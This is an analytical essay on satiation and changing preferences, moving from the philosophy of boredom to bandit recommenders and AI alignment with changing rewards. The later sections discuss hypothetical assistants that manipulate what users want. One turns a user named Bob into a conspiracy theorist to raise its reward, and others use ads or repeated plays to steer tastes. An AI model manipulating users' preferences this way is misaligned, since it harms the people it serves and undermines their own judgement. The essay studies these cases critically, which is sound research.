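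Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, doubts that new things would stay interesting. He suggests that a person who had seen billions of great works of art would still come across unfamiliar ones, but they would no longer be new in a way that engaged her. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think that people who argue like this may be imagining life as a library with a fixed number of books, whereas writers keep producing novels and new diseases keep appearing for doctors to cure. This reply doesn't refute Kagan's point, because a person could tire of novels in general however many new ones there were.

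Their other reply is stronger. Kagan writes as if the only reason to look at a painting were to get something out of it, after which nothing is left to "get". But someone who has had many friends doesn't conclude that she has got everything she can out of friendship. An experience can be valuable without teaching her anything. This also counts against Yudkowsky, who ties novelty to learning. A woman who has listened to the same partita every month for thirty years may have nothing more to learn from it, but it isn't obvious that her next hearing is worth less.

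Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also discuss the worry that people with endless time would never get round to anything. They answer that someone immune only to ageing and disease could still die in an accident. One researcher put the average lifespan of such people at 5,775 years. Even someone who couldn't die would have to hurry to see her child's first steps.

Forgetting could keep life interesting too. Christopher Belshaw points out that being bored by *Hamlet* on the twentieth viewing depends on remembering the first nineteen. An immortal with an ordinary memory might keep rereading the same novels, forget them each time and never lose interest. The experiments on memory and satiation make this plausible.

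Forgetting works rather like the pill. According to Pereira and Timmerman, Roy Perrett finds the prospect "nauseating". He agrees that the forgetful immortal wouldn't be bored, but thinks her life would be meaningless because she would keep losing progress towards her goals. If he is right, repetition can make a life worse without making any moment of it less pleasant.

### Is a life worth more than its moments?

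Compare two lives with equal pleasure at every moment. One contains many different activities, and the other repeats a single excellent day. Someone who thinks the varied life is better believes that a life can have value as a whole that isn't in any of its parts:

value of a life = sum of momentary pleasures + value of variety across the life

A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, gives variety no value of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure describes a simple view on which pleasure is a uniform feature of momentary experience and is obviously good. If only pleasure counts, and each moment has its own amount, the value of a life is the sum of those amounts.

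The hedonist can accept that tastes depend on history, and she will recommend an orange after a week of apples. But once she knows how much pleasure each day contains, she doesn't need to know what the woman ate or in what order. For someone who values the life as a whole, history affects both how much the woman enjoys each day and how good the days are together.

Many people probably feel that the repeated day is worse, but this feeling may be unreliable. A reader who imagines living the same day ten thousand times tends to imagine getting sick of it, even though in the example she wouldn't. The students choosing snacks made a similar mistake. People also remember varied playlists too fondly, so someone who pictures herself looking back on a varied life may be making the same error. But a person looking back may be judging whether she did enough with her time rather than trying to recall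 her total pleasure, and even a perfect record of her pleasure wouldn't show whether she did enough.

A harder problem for the defender of variety is that the repeated day also lacks other things. The person living it never finishes anything, watches a child grow up or understands something new. To find out whether variety itself adds value, we should compare lives that are alike in these respects. Suppose one person has a thousand different pleasant sensations, another has the same one a thousand times, and neither achieves anything. If the first life seems only slightly better, then most of the value we credited to variety comes from achievement, love and knowledge, which usually require variety.

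Hedonism has had little support in recent philosophy. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, wrote that it had "all but disappeared" after flourishing for about three centuries. But a person can reject hedonism without valuing variety for its own sake. For example, someone can think that friendship matters apart from pleasure and be happy to have the same three friends forever.

### Would the pill remove a defect?

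For a hedonist, satiation is a defect, though it usefully pushes people towards a balanced diet and makes them look for better options. If something else could produce these effects, a hedonist should recommend the pill. On Fischer's view, people have less reason to want it, because an immortal who spaces her pleasures well can already enjoy them repeatedly.

Someone who values variety for its own sake doesn't have to value satiation. The refugees in Sudan grew tired of their rations when they had little else to eat, so satiation mostly made their meals less enjoyable. A person who cares about variety could want to spare them this and still want everyone to have a varied life. Yudkowsky also separates the two. He doubts that people's present feelings of boredom closely follow his rule about mid-level novelty, and he is more interested in how boredom ought to work in the long run.

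Such a person might stop choosing variety after taking the pill. She now eats oranges partly because she gets tired of apples. With the pill, she would have to remember every day that a varied life is better and give up some enjoyment for it. If she doubts she would keep this up, she has a reason to refuse the pill even though she sees no value in satiation itself. A pill that removed satiation but left her wish for new experiences would suit her better.

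Williams's argument suggests a different reason for refusing the boredom pill. He thought that a person with a definite character has definite interests, and that these can run out. To never tire of anything, she might have to become very unlike her present self. Pereira and Timmerman discuss Jeff McMahan's example of a cure that would give a dying twenty-year-old about sixty happy years but completely change her tastes, friends and plans. They expect most people to hesitate or refuse. The boredom pill could change her much less, since it could leave her favourite things as they are. Whether she would still recognise herself probably depends on how many of her plans began with getting tired of something else.

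## What goes wrong when a learning system assumes fixed tastes?

When a music app plays someone a song, it can measure whether she likes that song, but not whether she would have liked the others. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about each one only by pulling its arm. For a recommender system, each arm is an item it could recommend, and the payout, or reward, is usually a measure of how much the person likes it.

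In the standard version, each arm's payouts vary at random around a fixed average, so the best policy is to always pull the arm with the highest average. Researchers judge an algorithm by its "regret", which is how much less it earns than it would have by pulling the best arm from the start. To keep regret low, an algorithm has to try every arm often enough to find the best one, then pull that one almost every time.

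The simplest method, explore-then-commit, tries the arms in rotation for a while and then stays with the one with the best average. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible values for each arm, draws a random value from each range, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Other algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty, like the formula in the restaurant example. All of these settle on one arm as evidence builds up.

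Suppose explore-then-commit chooses the woman's fruit, and she rates each piece accurately. It first gives her an apple, an orange, another apple and another orange. With the satiation numbers from the six-day example, her ratings average about 9.4 for the apples and 7.4 for the oranges, so it gives her only apples from then on. An apple's value to her soon drops almost to 5, while an orange would be worth nearly 8.

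An algorithm that keeps updating its averages does better, because her low ratings for apples bring down their average until it tries an orange. But it treats each low rating as evidence that apples are worse than it had estimated, when the rating mostly reflects how many she has just eaten. It doesn't account for her enjoying apples more after a few days without them.

### What six pieces of fruit would suggest

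Now suppose the woman chooses for herself, and over six days she picks an apple, an orange, an apple, an apple, an orange and an apple. An observer who assumes her tastes are fixed concludes that she prefers apples and that the two oranges are random noise. He predicts that on any future day she will pick an apple with probability two-thirds.

This forecast is fairly good for her total consumption but bad for particular days. If she always picks the better fruit, her choices repeat every five days, with three apples and two oranges. If he has to name one fruit each day, he will always say apple and be wrong two days out of five. On the day after an orange, he gives another orange a one-in-three chance, although in this example she never eats two oranges in a row. These errors would be a problem for someone packing her lunch, though not for a greengrocer deciding how much fruit to order.

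Her ratings would mislead him too. The four apples she picked were worth about 8.4 on average and the two oranges about 7.7, so he might advise her to eat only apples. But six apples in a row would average just 6.6. The apples she picked scored well partly because she ate them on days when she wasn't tired of them.

### Fifty comics in two orders

If tastes are fixed, the order in which people see a set of things should not affect their average enjoyment. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* with newspaper comics, which are quick to read and which few people feel strongly about. People recruited online read ten comics from each of five series, each from a different genre, in less than half an hour. Forty people saw the genres in rotation, and another 38 saw the same fifty comics one genre at a time. Everyone rated each comic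 from 1 to 9 and answered a question about it, such as how many characters it showed, to check that they were paying attention.

The table shows how much higher the average rating was when the genres rotated. A negative number means that people who saw the genres in blocks gave higher ratings.

| Genre | Everyone | Less frequent readers | Daily readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
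| Gag | 0.13 | 0.64 | −0.56 |
| Political, conservative | 0.45 | 1.27 | −0.69 |
| Office | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.65 |
| Political, liberal | 0.57 | 1.48 | −0.66 |

When all participants are analysed together, Liu and colleagues count the gaps for family comics and both political series as statistically significant. They allowed a 10% chance of at least one false positive across the five tests. At the more usual 5%, the gap for family comics would not be significant.

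Ratings averaged about 0.3 points higher in rotation than in blocks, and fatigue that lowered ratings equally in both groups would not explain that gap. It could explain a gap in a single genre, because a genre that comes last in the blocks gets all its ratings from tired readers, while in rotation its ratings are spread over the session. But the genres that came early in the blocks would gain what the late ones lost, so the average gap across genres would be zero. Blocks may have been more tiring than rotation, but that would itself be an effect of repetition.

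Chance is harder to rule out. The 95% interval for the liberal political comics runs from 0.30 to 0.84, but Liu and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual ratings, as if each came from a different person. Someone who dislikes political cartoons will probably give all ten a low rating, so ten ratings from her are much less informative than one each from ten people. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the interval suggests. The researchers also describe a significance test that shuffles people, rather than individual ratings, between the groups, which should avoid this problem. But its results are almost exactly what the narrow intervals imply, so they may understate the uncertainty too.

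People who saw the genres in rotation gave the fifty comics an average total of 316.5 points, and those who saw them in blocks gave 301.6. The intervals reported for these totals, 216 to 417 and 201 to 427, are so wide that they must describe the spread between individuals. By a rough estimate, with that much spread and about forty people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 15 points or more over 20% of the time.

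The split between daily and less frequent readers is weaker evidence still, although the gaps are larger and are in the same direction in all five genres. Only 16 daily readers saw blocks and 17 saw rotation. The same people rated every genre, so a few generous raters in one group would raise all five of its averages. Among daily readers, the gap between the groups stayed about the same through the session, as it would if one group gave higher ratings in general. Among less frequent readers, the gap grew, which fits satiation better. Daily readers may enjoy long runs of one series, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

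Another 164 people in the same study read comics chosen by standard bandit algorithms, all of which assume fixed tastes. Their average totals ranged from 308 to 324, compared with 319 for people who picked each genre themselves. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that algorithms with this wrong assumption did worse than plain rotation. One of them, explore-then-commit, settled on a single genre after about six comics and had the highest average total of all, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Other experiments have shown that liking can change within minutes, but this one doesn't establish how much worse a recommender does by ignoring such changes.

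### Planning around a person's satiation

Two years before the comics experiment, Liu and colleagues built the linear satiation rule from the fruit example into a bandit problem they called "rebounding bandits".

Taking the best option now can be a mistake under this rule because it lowers that option's value later. An apple today takes 2.5 points off an apple tomorrow, 1.25 off one the day after, and so on. An algorithm that uses only today's values leaves out these losses, so it would have served her only apples in the example where a fresh orange was worth 5.

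If all the options are equally good and tire her at the same rate, these losses depend only on how far apart she spaces repeats of each option. For every pair of days on which she eats the same fruit, she loses 2.5 points if the days are consecutive, 1.25 if they are two days apart and about 0.6 if three apart. With three such fruits, rotation keeps repeats as far apart as possible, so no other order does better. A recommender can rotate the fruits without knowing how quickly she tires or recovers.

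When the options differ, the system has to plan. With five options and thirty turns, there are about 10²¹ possible sequences. In one simulation, finding the best sequence took 1,610 seconds. Planning up to fifteen turns at a time took less than two seconds and gave a similar total reward.

To plan, the system first has to learn how each option satiates. "Explore-Estimate-Plan", the paper's method, serves each option many times in a row and records how far each rating falls below the first. If apples score 10, 7.5, 6.25 and 5.63, the falls are 0, 2.5, 3.75 and 4.38. Each fall after the first is half the one before plus 2.5. A straight line fitted to each fall against the one before has a slope of 0.5, which is the share of satiation that lasts from one day to the next. Dividing 2.5 by this slope gives 5, the number of points by which one unit of satiation lowers the rating. With real people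 the falls would be irregular, and the system would need about four times as many servings to halve its error.

The system then uses these estimates to plan several turns ahead. The learning phase takes up about 100 of the first thousand turns, or 10,000 of the first million, so its share shrinks. But during this phase, the person gets long runs of the same thing, which makes her tire of it. The method also treats the first rating of each option as exact. If the woman rated her first apple a point too high, every later fall would look a point too large. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on simulated people who followed the rule.

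### Time since last use, or total use?

Other bandit models use simpler records of the past. In some, an option's value depends on how many times the person has had it, and in others, only on how long ago she last had it. When she tires of a song, a recommender using the first kind of model should find her another, because a rest won't restore the song's value. A recommender using the second kind should wait and play the song again.

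Each family leaves out something that people's behaviour seems to show. In the first, someone who ate macaroni once a week would tire of it as fast as someone who ate it at every meal. In the second, the effect of hearing a chorus twenty times would wear off as quickly as the effect of hearing it once. A satiation level avoids both mistakes because it builds up with use and fades with time, but it eventually fades completely, so it leaves out any permanent loss of appeal.

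Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, combine the two kinds of effect in a model of how often to show someone an advertisement:

reward from an ad = gain from familiarity − *c* × (sum of *δ*^(time since each earlier ad))

The first term, the gain, depends only on how many times she has seen the ad. The second term is her irritation. Each earlier showing adds to it by an amount that fades with time. The parameter *δ*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly that amount fades, and *c* sets how much the irritation matters. Once the advertiser has decided how many ads to show, the first term is fixed, so the best times to show them depend only on the second.

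In this model, spacing ads evenly, as advertisers often do, is best only when irritation fades fast. Suppose an advertiser shows four ads during a programme, and half of the irritation from an ad at the beginning remains at the end. The irritation adds up to 4.14 units with even spacing, but 4.00 with two ads at the start and two at the end. The total is lower because an ad in the middle is fairly close to all the others, while one at either end is far from most of them. This resembles Baucells and Sarin's result that a person should take larger helpings at the beginning and end of a plan.

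The model shows that a system can keep both records at once, but it has not been fitted to anyone's reactions to ads. Its reward is also the advertiser's, which could be sales, so viewers may not like a schedule that scores well.

### What newer recommenders assume

Much of the recent theory lets the past affect what people want, but often only in one direction. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) models a recommender that repeatedly offers a user a short menu. Her chance of picking each item depends on a fading record of her earlier picks. If each pick loses 1% of its weight with every new one, the record covers roughly the last hundred picks, compared with about ten if it loses 10%.

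When a person's tastes depend on a long memory of past picks, they change slowly enough for the recommender to measure them by experiment, but when the memory is short, a few picks can transform them. Agarwal and Brown prove that in some such cases even the best algorithm learns very slowly. They get better results for short memories by assuming that an item's appeal rises roughly in line with its share of the remembered picks. That assumption fits habits but not satiation, where an item's appeal falls as its share grows.

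Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past*, also assume that the more often someone has chosen an option, the more likely they are to choose it again. They applied a statistical method based on this assumption to film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation website, treating each film a user rated as a choice between comedy and romance. The estimated chance that a user's next choice would be a comedy was 47% if a third of their earlier choices had been comedies, and 69% if two-thirds had been. A separate estimate that did not require the chance to rise with past choices gave almost the same figures.

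This pattern does not show that watching comedies makes people want more of them. The method pools tens of thousands of users, and those who like comedies will have watched more of them in the past and will watch more in future, even if no one's taste changes. The pattern could appear even if everyone satiated. Suppose half the users repeatedly watch three comedies and then a romance, and the other half three romances and then a comedy. Everyone switches after a run of the same genre, yet a user's past share of comedies still predicts the next choice. To detect satiation, the method would have to use recent choices within each person's history. Sadhukhan and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

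A recommender that tries to prevent boredom can also overdo variety. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, asked when people stop benefiting from unfamiliar recommendations. They ran four standard recommenders on past film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from the music site Last.fm. They sorted the resulting lists by how evenly each covered different categories, and counted a list as a success if it included the item the person went on to choose.

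On the music data, one recommender's success rate fell as its lists became more varied, while another's rose at first and then levelled off. Success rates changed less with variety on the film data. People with short histories seemed to reach their limit for variety sooner. Ayiku and colleagues conclude that recommenders should adjust the amount of novelty to each person.

That advice may be right, but this is weak evidence for it. Nobody in the records ever saw these lists, so a success means only that the recommender predicted what someone chose without its help. A varied list may match fewer of a person's recorded choices and still please her more, because it might include something she would enjoy but would never have looked for. The result for short histories may also come from how the researchers found each person's limit, which was the first level of variety at which success failed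 to rise. Someone with few recorded choices may have no successes at either of the first two levels. Because her success did not rise, she counts as having had enough novelty already.

AI assistants that keep notes about their users between conversations can make the same mistake as the observer with the fruit. If a user mentions eating apples all week, an assistant might write down "prefers apples" and suggest them again on the eighth day. If it wrote down what she ate and when, it could work out that she might now want an orange. Dated notes take up more space and raise more privacy concerns. They would also be incomplete, since she won't mention everything she eats. An assistant that hasn't heard about her last four apples will overestimate how ready she is for another.

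### Tired, inconsistent, better informed or changed

When a person's choices vary, a system that allows for satiation still has to rule out other causes. The pattern over time can help.

| Cause | Does recent use predict the change? | What happens after a long break? |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Yes | The old preference returns |
| Noise | No | Choices vary as before |
| Learning what one likes | Mostly during the first few tries | The new preference stays |
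| Changed values | Not necessarily | The new preference stays |

Even the first two take time to tell apart. In the six-day example, the woman ate an apple after each of her two oranges. If she were picking at random, with a two-thirds chance of an apple each day, this would happen 44% of the time. An observer would need to see about eight oranges, each followed by an apple, before random picking became an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that pattern about 4% of the time. At her usual rate, eating eight oranges would take three weeks.

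An experiment is faster and more convincing than waiting. A recommender could randomly vary how soon it repeats an item and test whether liking depends on the gap. It also has to keep offering people things they seem to have stopped liking. If it drops a song after a listener gives it two low ratings, it can't find out whether she was temporarily tired of the song or had come to dislike it for good.

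Learning and changed values can leave identical records, so telling them apart usually requires asking the person. Someone who gave up apples out of concern for the pickers would probably go back to them if a better employer bought the orchard, but a system could test that only if it already knew about the pickers.

### Asking the same moral question twice

People also change their answers when they have nothing to get tired of. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions differed in eight ways, including the patient's number of children, the years of life a transplant would add and the time already spent waiting. Each session had 60 questions, and people could do up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the questions came up twice in every session, with the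 patients and details rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

When asked the same question repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the considerations were evenly balanced. People who weighed more of the details changed their answers more.

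The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Some disagreement would appear even if nothing had changed, because a model fitted to 60 inconsistent answers is unreliable.

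The people who changed their answers least relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues think a system should learn from the first kind of change and ignore the second, but they could not tell from the choices alone which had happened. They suggest also collecting people's reasons for their choices.

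This instability makes people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable by both measures than for people who were stable by both. Part of that gap is unavoidable. If someone gives her less common answer to a question 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the same answer will be wrong at least 20% of the time. But in three of four tests, errors for the least stable people also grew as the questions got further from those used in training. Random slips at a constant rate wouldn't cause that, so some of these people had probably changed how they decided.

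Satiation explains these results poorly. Choosing the patient with more children on Monday doesn't use up a person's concern for children, and after a few days' rest her answers were no closer to her earlier ones and, if anything, further away. Boredom with the task may have contributed, since sixty questions in a row could make anyone careless, but that would affect the quality of her answers, not how much she values either patient's life. A system that wrongly attributed this instability to satiation might infer that she wanted variety and start alternating between the kinds of patient who get the kidney.

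## When a person's wants change, which of them should count?

On Sunday a woman orders her dinners for the five working days ahead. She hasn't had curry for weeks and would like it every evening, but after eating it on Monday she will much prefer soup on Tuesday. Suppose curry is worth 10 to her if she didn't have it the evening before and 1 if she did, and soup is always worth 6. Five curries would give her 14 points of enjoyment. Curry on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, with soup in between, would give her 42, which is the most she can get.

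Someone ordering for her could go by what she wants on Sunday and send five curries. He could go by what she will want when each meal arrives, and alternate dishes. He could give some weight to both. Or he could tell her on Sunday how she will feel each evening, ask her to judge the week as a whole, and send whatever she picks. Here her informed judgement will match her wants at mealtimes, because once she knows she will be sick of curry on Tuesday, she has no reason to ask for it. Philosophers have mostly discussed cases in which a person's informed judgement differs from what she wants at the time.

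### A poet, a roller coaster and a priest

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, and that he no longer does. Most people would say that he has no reason to write poems now just because he wanted to for so many years. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that a rational person cares equally about all parts of her life. If she should save for her retirement because it doesn't matter when a want occurs, her past wants should count too.

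Parfit also notes that people want some things only if they'll still want them when the time comes. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. Parfit's wish to be a poet had no such condition. The woman's wish for curry on Tuesday did, so sending her soup doesn't override what she wanted on Sunday.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), describes a six-year-old who decides he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Hardly anyone would give this wish much weight in planning the boy's life. In another example, a man who has rejected religion for most of his life wants no priest at his deathbed, but asks for one when he is dying. Brandt concludes that we can't make sense of maximising the satisfaction of desires that change, and that we should aim at happiness instead. Aiming at happiness works well for the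 dinners, where it means choosing the 42-point order. In the deathbed example, it means calling the priest if he would comfort the dying man, and the man's lifelong convictions matter only if they affect how he feels.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) as arguing that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. Suppose that, in choosing Tuesday's dinner, the woman gives her Sunday taste a weight of 0.6 and her Tuesday taste a weight of 0.4. Curry scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 and soup scores 6, so she orders curry.

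This weighting uses the same arithmetic as projection bias with *b* at 0.6. It would be a mistake as a prediction of how much she will enjoy the curry, and it seems no better as a policy, because she will eat Tuesday's dinner with the taste she has on Tuesday. If she gave her Sunday taste no weight, she would simply be following her wants at mealtimes. Past values have a stronger claim to count when they concern more than enjoyment, as the dying man's did.

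In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) think Pettigrew's theory is a significant step forward but point out that a person who resets her weights at every decision may not stick to her plans. If the woman always gives her present taste a weight of 0.6, on Tuesday curry scores only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10, or 4.6, and she cancels the order she placed on Sunday. They also doubt that weights and values can be separated, because what someone values today may already include how much she cares about what she will want later.

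### Why being tired of curry is an easier case

Like the apple-eater who foresees that she will be sated, the woman has the same preference on Sunday and on Tuesday about what to eat the day after a curry.

When people's values change, their earlier and later selves often lack this kind of agreement. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit a large estate and plans to give the land to the peasants, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he changes his mind and begs her. If she revokes it when he is older, she does what he wants at that point, but also what he had asked her not to do. Sending the woman soup on Tuesday, by contrast, doesn't go against anything she asks for on reflection.

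But people don't always endorse the wants that satiation gives them. A violinist may be sick of a concerto a week before she performs it, and a patient may be sick of the plain food that protects his kidneys. Both may have expected this and asked their friends to ignore their complaints. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and later asks it for fast food. If Alice is only tired of salad, a different healthy meal should satisfy her, and the assistant can respect both requests. If she wants only fries, the assistant has to choose between the two requests.

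A person can also endorse a later want but object to how she came to have it. Suppose a music service pays less for some songs than for others. It plays a listener's expensive favourite until she can't stand it, then offers her cheaper songs. She now sincerely prefers the cheaper ones, and would have said the same if asked beforehand what she would want after so many plays. She can still object that she never agreed to hear her favourite that many times.

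The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul have suggested that steering someone's choices is legitimate if she judges afterwards that she is better off. The music service passes this test if the listener is pleased with her new songs. Carroll and colleagues report Pettigrew's objection that the steering may have manipulated the judgement the test relies on. Pettigrew proposes a stricter test, that the person approves both before and after. The music service would probably fail it, because most listeners would refuse if they knew about the scheme in advance. Monday's curry passes, because the woman accepts on Sunday that it will put her off curry for a day, and on Tuesday she is still glad she ate it.

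### An assistant that changes what a person wants

Designers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts in a series of steps, a reward function scores each step, and the system learns to get the highest total score. When the system acts on a person's behalf, a single reward function usually represents what she wants.

Carroll and colleagues replace this function with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state as well as the outside world. Each function can score any step, including one that happens while the person is in a different state. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may have a view about what someone should have shown him before he became one.

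The designer therefore has to decide which scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which scores they count, and we can try them on the dinners. The woman is either fresh or tired of curry. She scores any curry 10 when fresh and 1 when tired. Soup scores 6 in both states. If the assistant orders nothing, she has bread and cheese, which scores 2 in both. Curry leaves her tired the next evening, and anything else leaves her fresh. She starts the week fresh.

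| Objective | Scores that count | What the assistant orders | Her enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those of her state at each dinner | Curry and soup in turn | 42 |
| Myopic reward | The same, but looking only one dinner ahead | Curry and soup in turn | 42 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The same as real-time, but her states must be what they would have been without the assistant | Four soups, then curry | 34 |
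| Final reward | Those of her state after the last dinner | Four curries, then soup | 19 |
| Initial reward | Those of her state at the start | Five curries | 14 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those of the states she would have been in without the assistant | Five curries | 14 |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state the designer picks | Five curries (fresh) or five soups (tired) | 14 or 30 |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state, each of which must score the plan at least as high as having no assistant | Any plan of curry and soup except five curries | 19 to 42 |

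Real-time and myopic reward both lead to sensible advice here, but real-time reward is safer. Maximizing myopic reward means picking the best meal each day, which can go wrong when the alternative has little value, as when a fresh orange was worth only 5.

Under final reward, the assistant ends the week with soup so that the woman will no longer be tired of curry when she looks back. She then scores the four curries at 40, although she enjoyed only the first. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles this objective, because the answer can influence the person who rates it.

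Initial reward leaves out every change in the person's wants after Sunday. Carroll and colleagues show the same problem with a version of Parfit's poet. He wants a life of poetry at the start, so his assistant pushes him into it, then keeps encouraging him to stay after he has come to hate it.

### The best rule for dinner is dangerous elsewhere

Real-time reward does much worse when an assistant can change a person's convictions. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he has seen some, he believes them and rates each further one at 100. Over three steps, leaving him alone gives 30 points, while showing him conspiracy theories every time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An assistant that maximizes real-time reward therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

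Carroll and colleagues then give the same numbers to a woman who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once it has, she is glad and wants more nudges. Many people would judge the trainer more kindly than Bob's assistant. If they are right, no objective that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both cases. The dinners are an easy case because the woman eating them, fresh or tired, would approve of the same week of meals if someone described it to her in full, and the numbers don't include that approval either.

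Maximising real-time reward can even mean choosing something that a person rejects in every state. Suppose an assistant can show the woman snack adverts that make her crave snacks the next evening, and that she scores everything higher while craving. Without the craving, she scores an evening without adverts at 5 and one with adverts at 0. With it, the scores are 25 and 20, so she prefers no adverts in either state. But five evenings without them total 25, while adverts on the first four total 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25, or 85. Carroll and colleagues use these numbers, though not the snacks, to question whether we can add up scores from different states. The 42 points for alternating curry and soup depend on the same kind of addition. Myopic reward doesn't, because it only compares meals as she sees them on one evening.

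### Recording yesterday's dinner

The eight objectives lead to different choices of dinner because the woman, before she tires of curry, scores every curry at 10, including those she would eat after tiring of it. As with the apples, one fixed function is enough if the description of each meal includes what she ate the evening before. All eight objectives then lead to the 42-point order, because there is only one function to apply.

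Carroll and colleagues think it is debatable whether a person's reward has changed when they don't want a second breakfast right after the first. They lean towards the view that satiation generally shouldn't count as a change of reward. But they doubt that designers can fully separate satiation from preferences, beliefs and moods in what a system learns from people's feedback.

They also prove that we can rewrite any of their objectives as a single reward function over whole histories, much as economists can describe a changing taste as a fixed ranking of sequences. But someone has to choose the objective first. The woman can make that choice for her dinners herself on Sunday. Bob can't settle his case this way, because he would choose differently before and after the conspiracy theories.

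### Two safeguards that go too far

A designer who worries about Bob might forbid the assistant to change anyone's preferences. Constrained real-time reward does this, and it allows curry only on Friday, when the resulting change in the woman's preferences comes after the week has ended. The assistant can serve soup on the other days only because the example assumes that nobody tires of soup. If every dish made the woman want it less the next day, the assistant could order nothing until Friday.

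The result also depends on what she would do without the assistant. Suppose she would cook herself curry every evening and be tired of it from Tuesday on. The rule then requires the assistant to keep her tired of curry by serving it from Monday to Thursday. The assistant can send soup only on Friday, for a total of 19 points.

How long a change in a person's wants lasts can't be the only test of whether it is acceptable. A milder rule could forbid only lasting changes, such as those that remain after a month's break. It would allow any ordinary dinner, but it would also allow adverts that make her crave snacks for an evening. And it would stop an assistant from helping her learn to love opera.

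The other safeguard requires that no version of the person be worse off than she would have been without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues call this "unambiguous desirability", the UD in ParetoUD. The "Pareto" part means that, among the plans that meet this requirement, the assistant must pick one that no other beats by scoring higher in some state and at least as high in the rest. The safeguard resembles Pettigrew's test of approval before and after, extended to every state the person could be in.

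For the dinners, this rule excludes only the plan with five curries and gives no reason to prefer the best of the other plans to the worst. It becomes much stricter if soup is unavailable and the assistant can order only curry or nothing. Curry on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, with bread and cheese in between, would give the woman 34 points of enjoyment, compared with 10 for bread and cheese all week. But the tired scores for the same plans are 7 and 10, so the rule forbids the curry plan. It forbids any plan with even one curry for the same reason, so the assistant orders nothing.

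Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is often this cautious, and suggest that if it permits no action, designers may need to reflect on whether to build the system at all. That may be good advice about Bob's assistant, but it is a poor reason not to build one that orders dinner. The objection to the dinner assistant comes from taking the scores the woman gives dishes when she is tired of them and applying them to meals she would eat when she isn't. It no longer holds if the scores take account of what she ate the evening before.

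### Passing wants and lasting commitments

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should stop treating a person's preferences as a fixed target and consider how AI systems affect the way those preferences develop over time. In their view, a person's values should develop coherently, on the basis of good information, and in a way she endorses on reflection. They also argue that systems should be limited in how far they can manipulate her, and should leave her better able to act when the future is uncertain.

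They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments such as plans and identities, and abstract values. The layers are the most useful part for thinking about satiation. Monday's curry changes only a short-term want, so an assistant could be free to cause and follow such changes while taking much more care with the other layers. That rule would let an assistant influence what someone wants for dinner but would rule out what happened to Bob. The layers also fit the violinist, since her weariness is a passing want, while the concert is a long-term commitment.

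A person's deeper commitments shouldn't always override what she wants now. Someone who has been bored at work for three years may need a holiday, or she may have picked the wrong career. An assistant that always favors her commitments will encourage her to stay in either case.

Kanwal and Tran also stress that asking people about their preferences can change them. This is a practical problem with satiation, because people who counted their swallows tired of their food sooner. An assistant that asks the woman every evening whether she is tired of curry might cause her to tire of it.

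### Always a day behind

Tomašev and colleagues study whether AI assistants could hold back changes in the values of whole populations. In their model, each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it at every step:

next estimate = (1 − *λ*) × present estimate + *λ* × the user's present values

The assistant also pulls the user's values towards its estimate of them. When *λ* is small, that estimate is out of date, so the assistant draws the user back towards what they used to value. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants that adapt more readily may be preferable.

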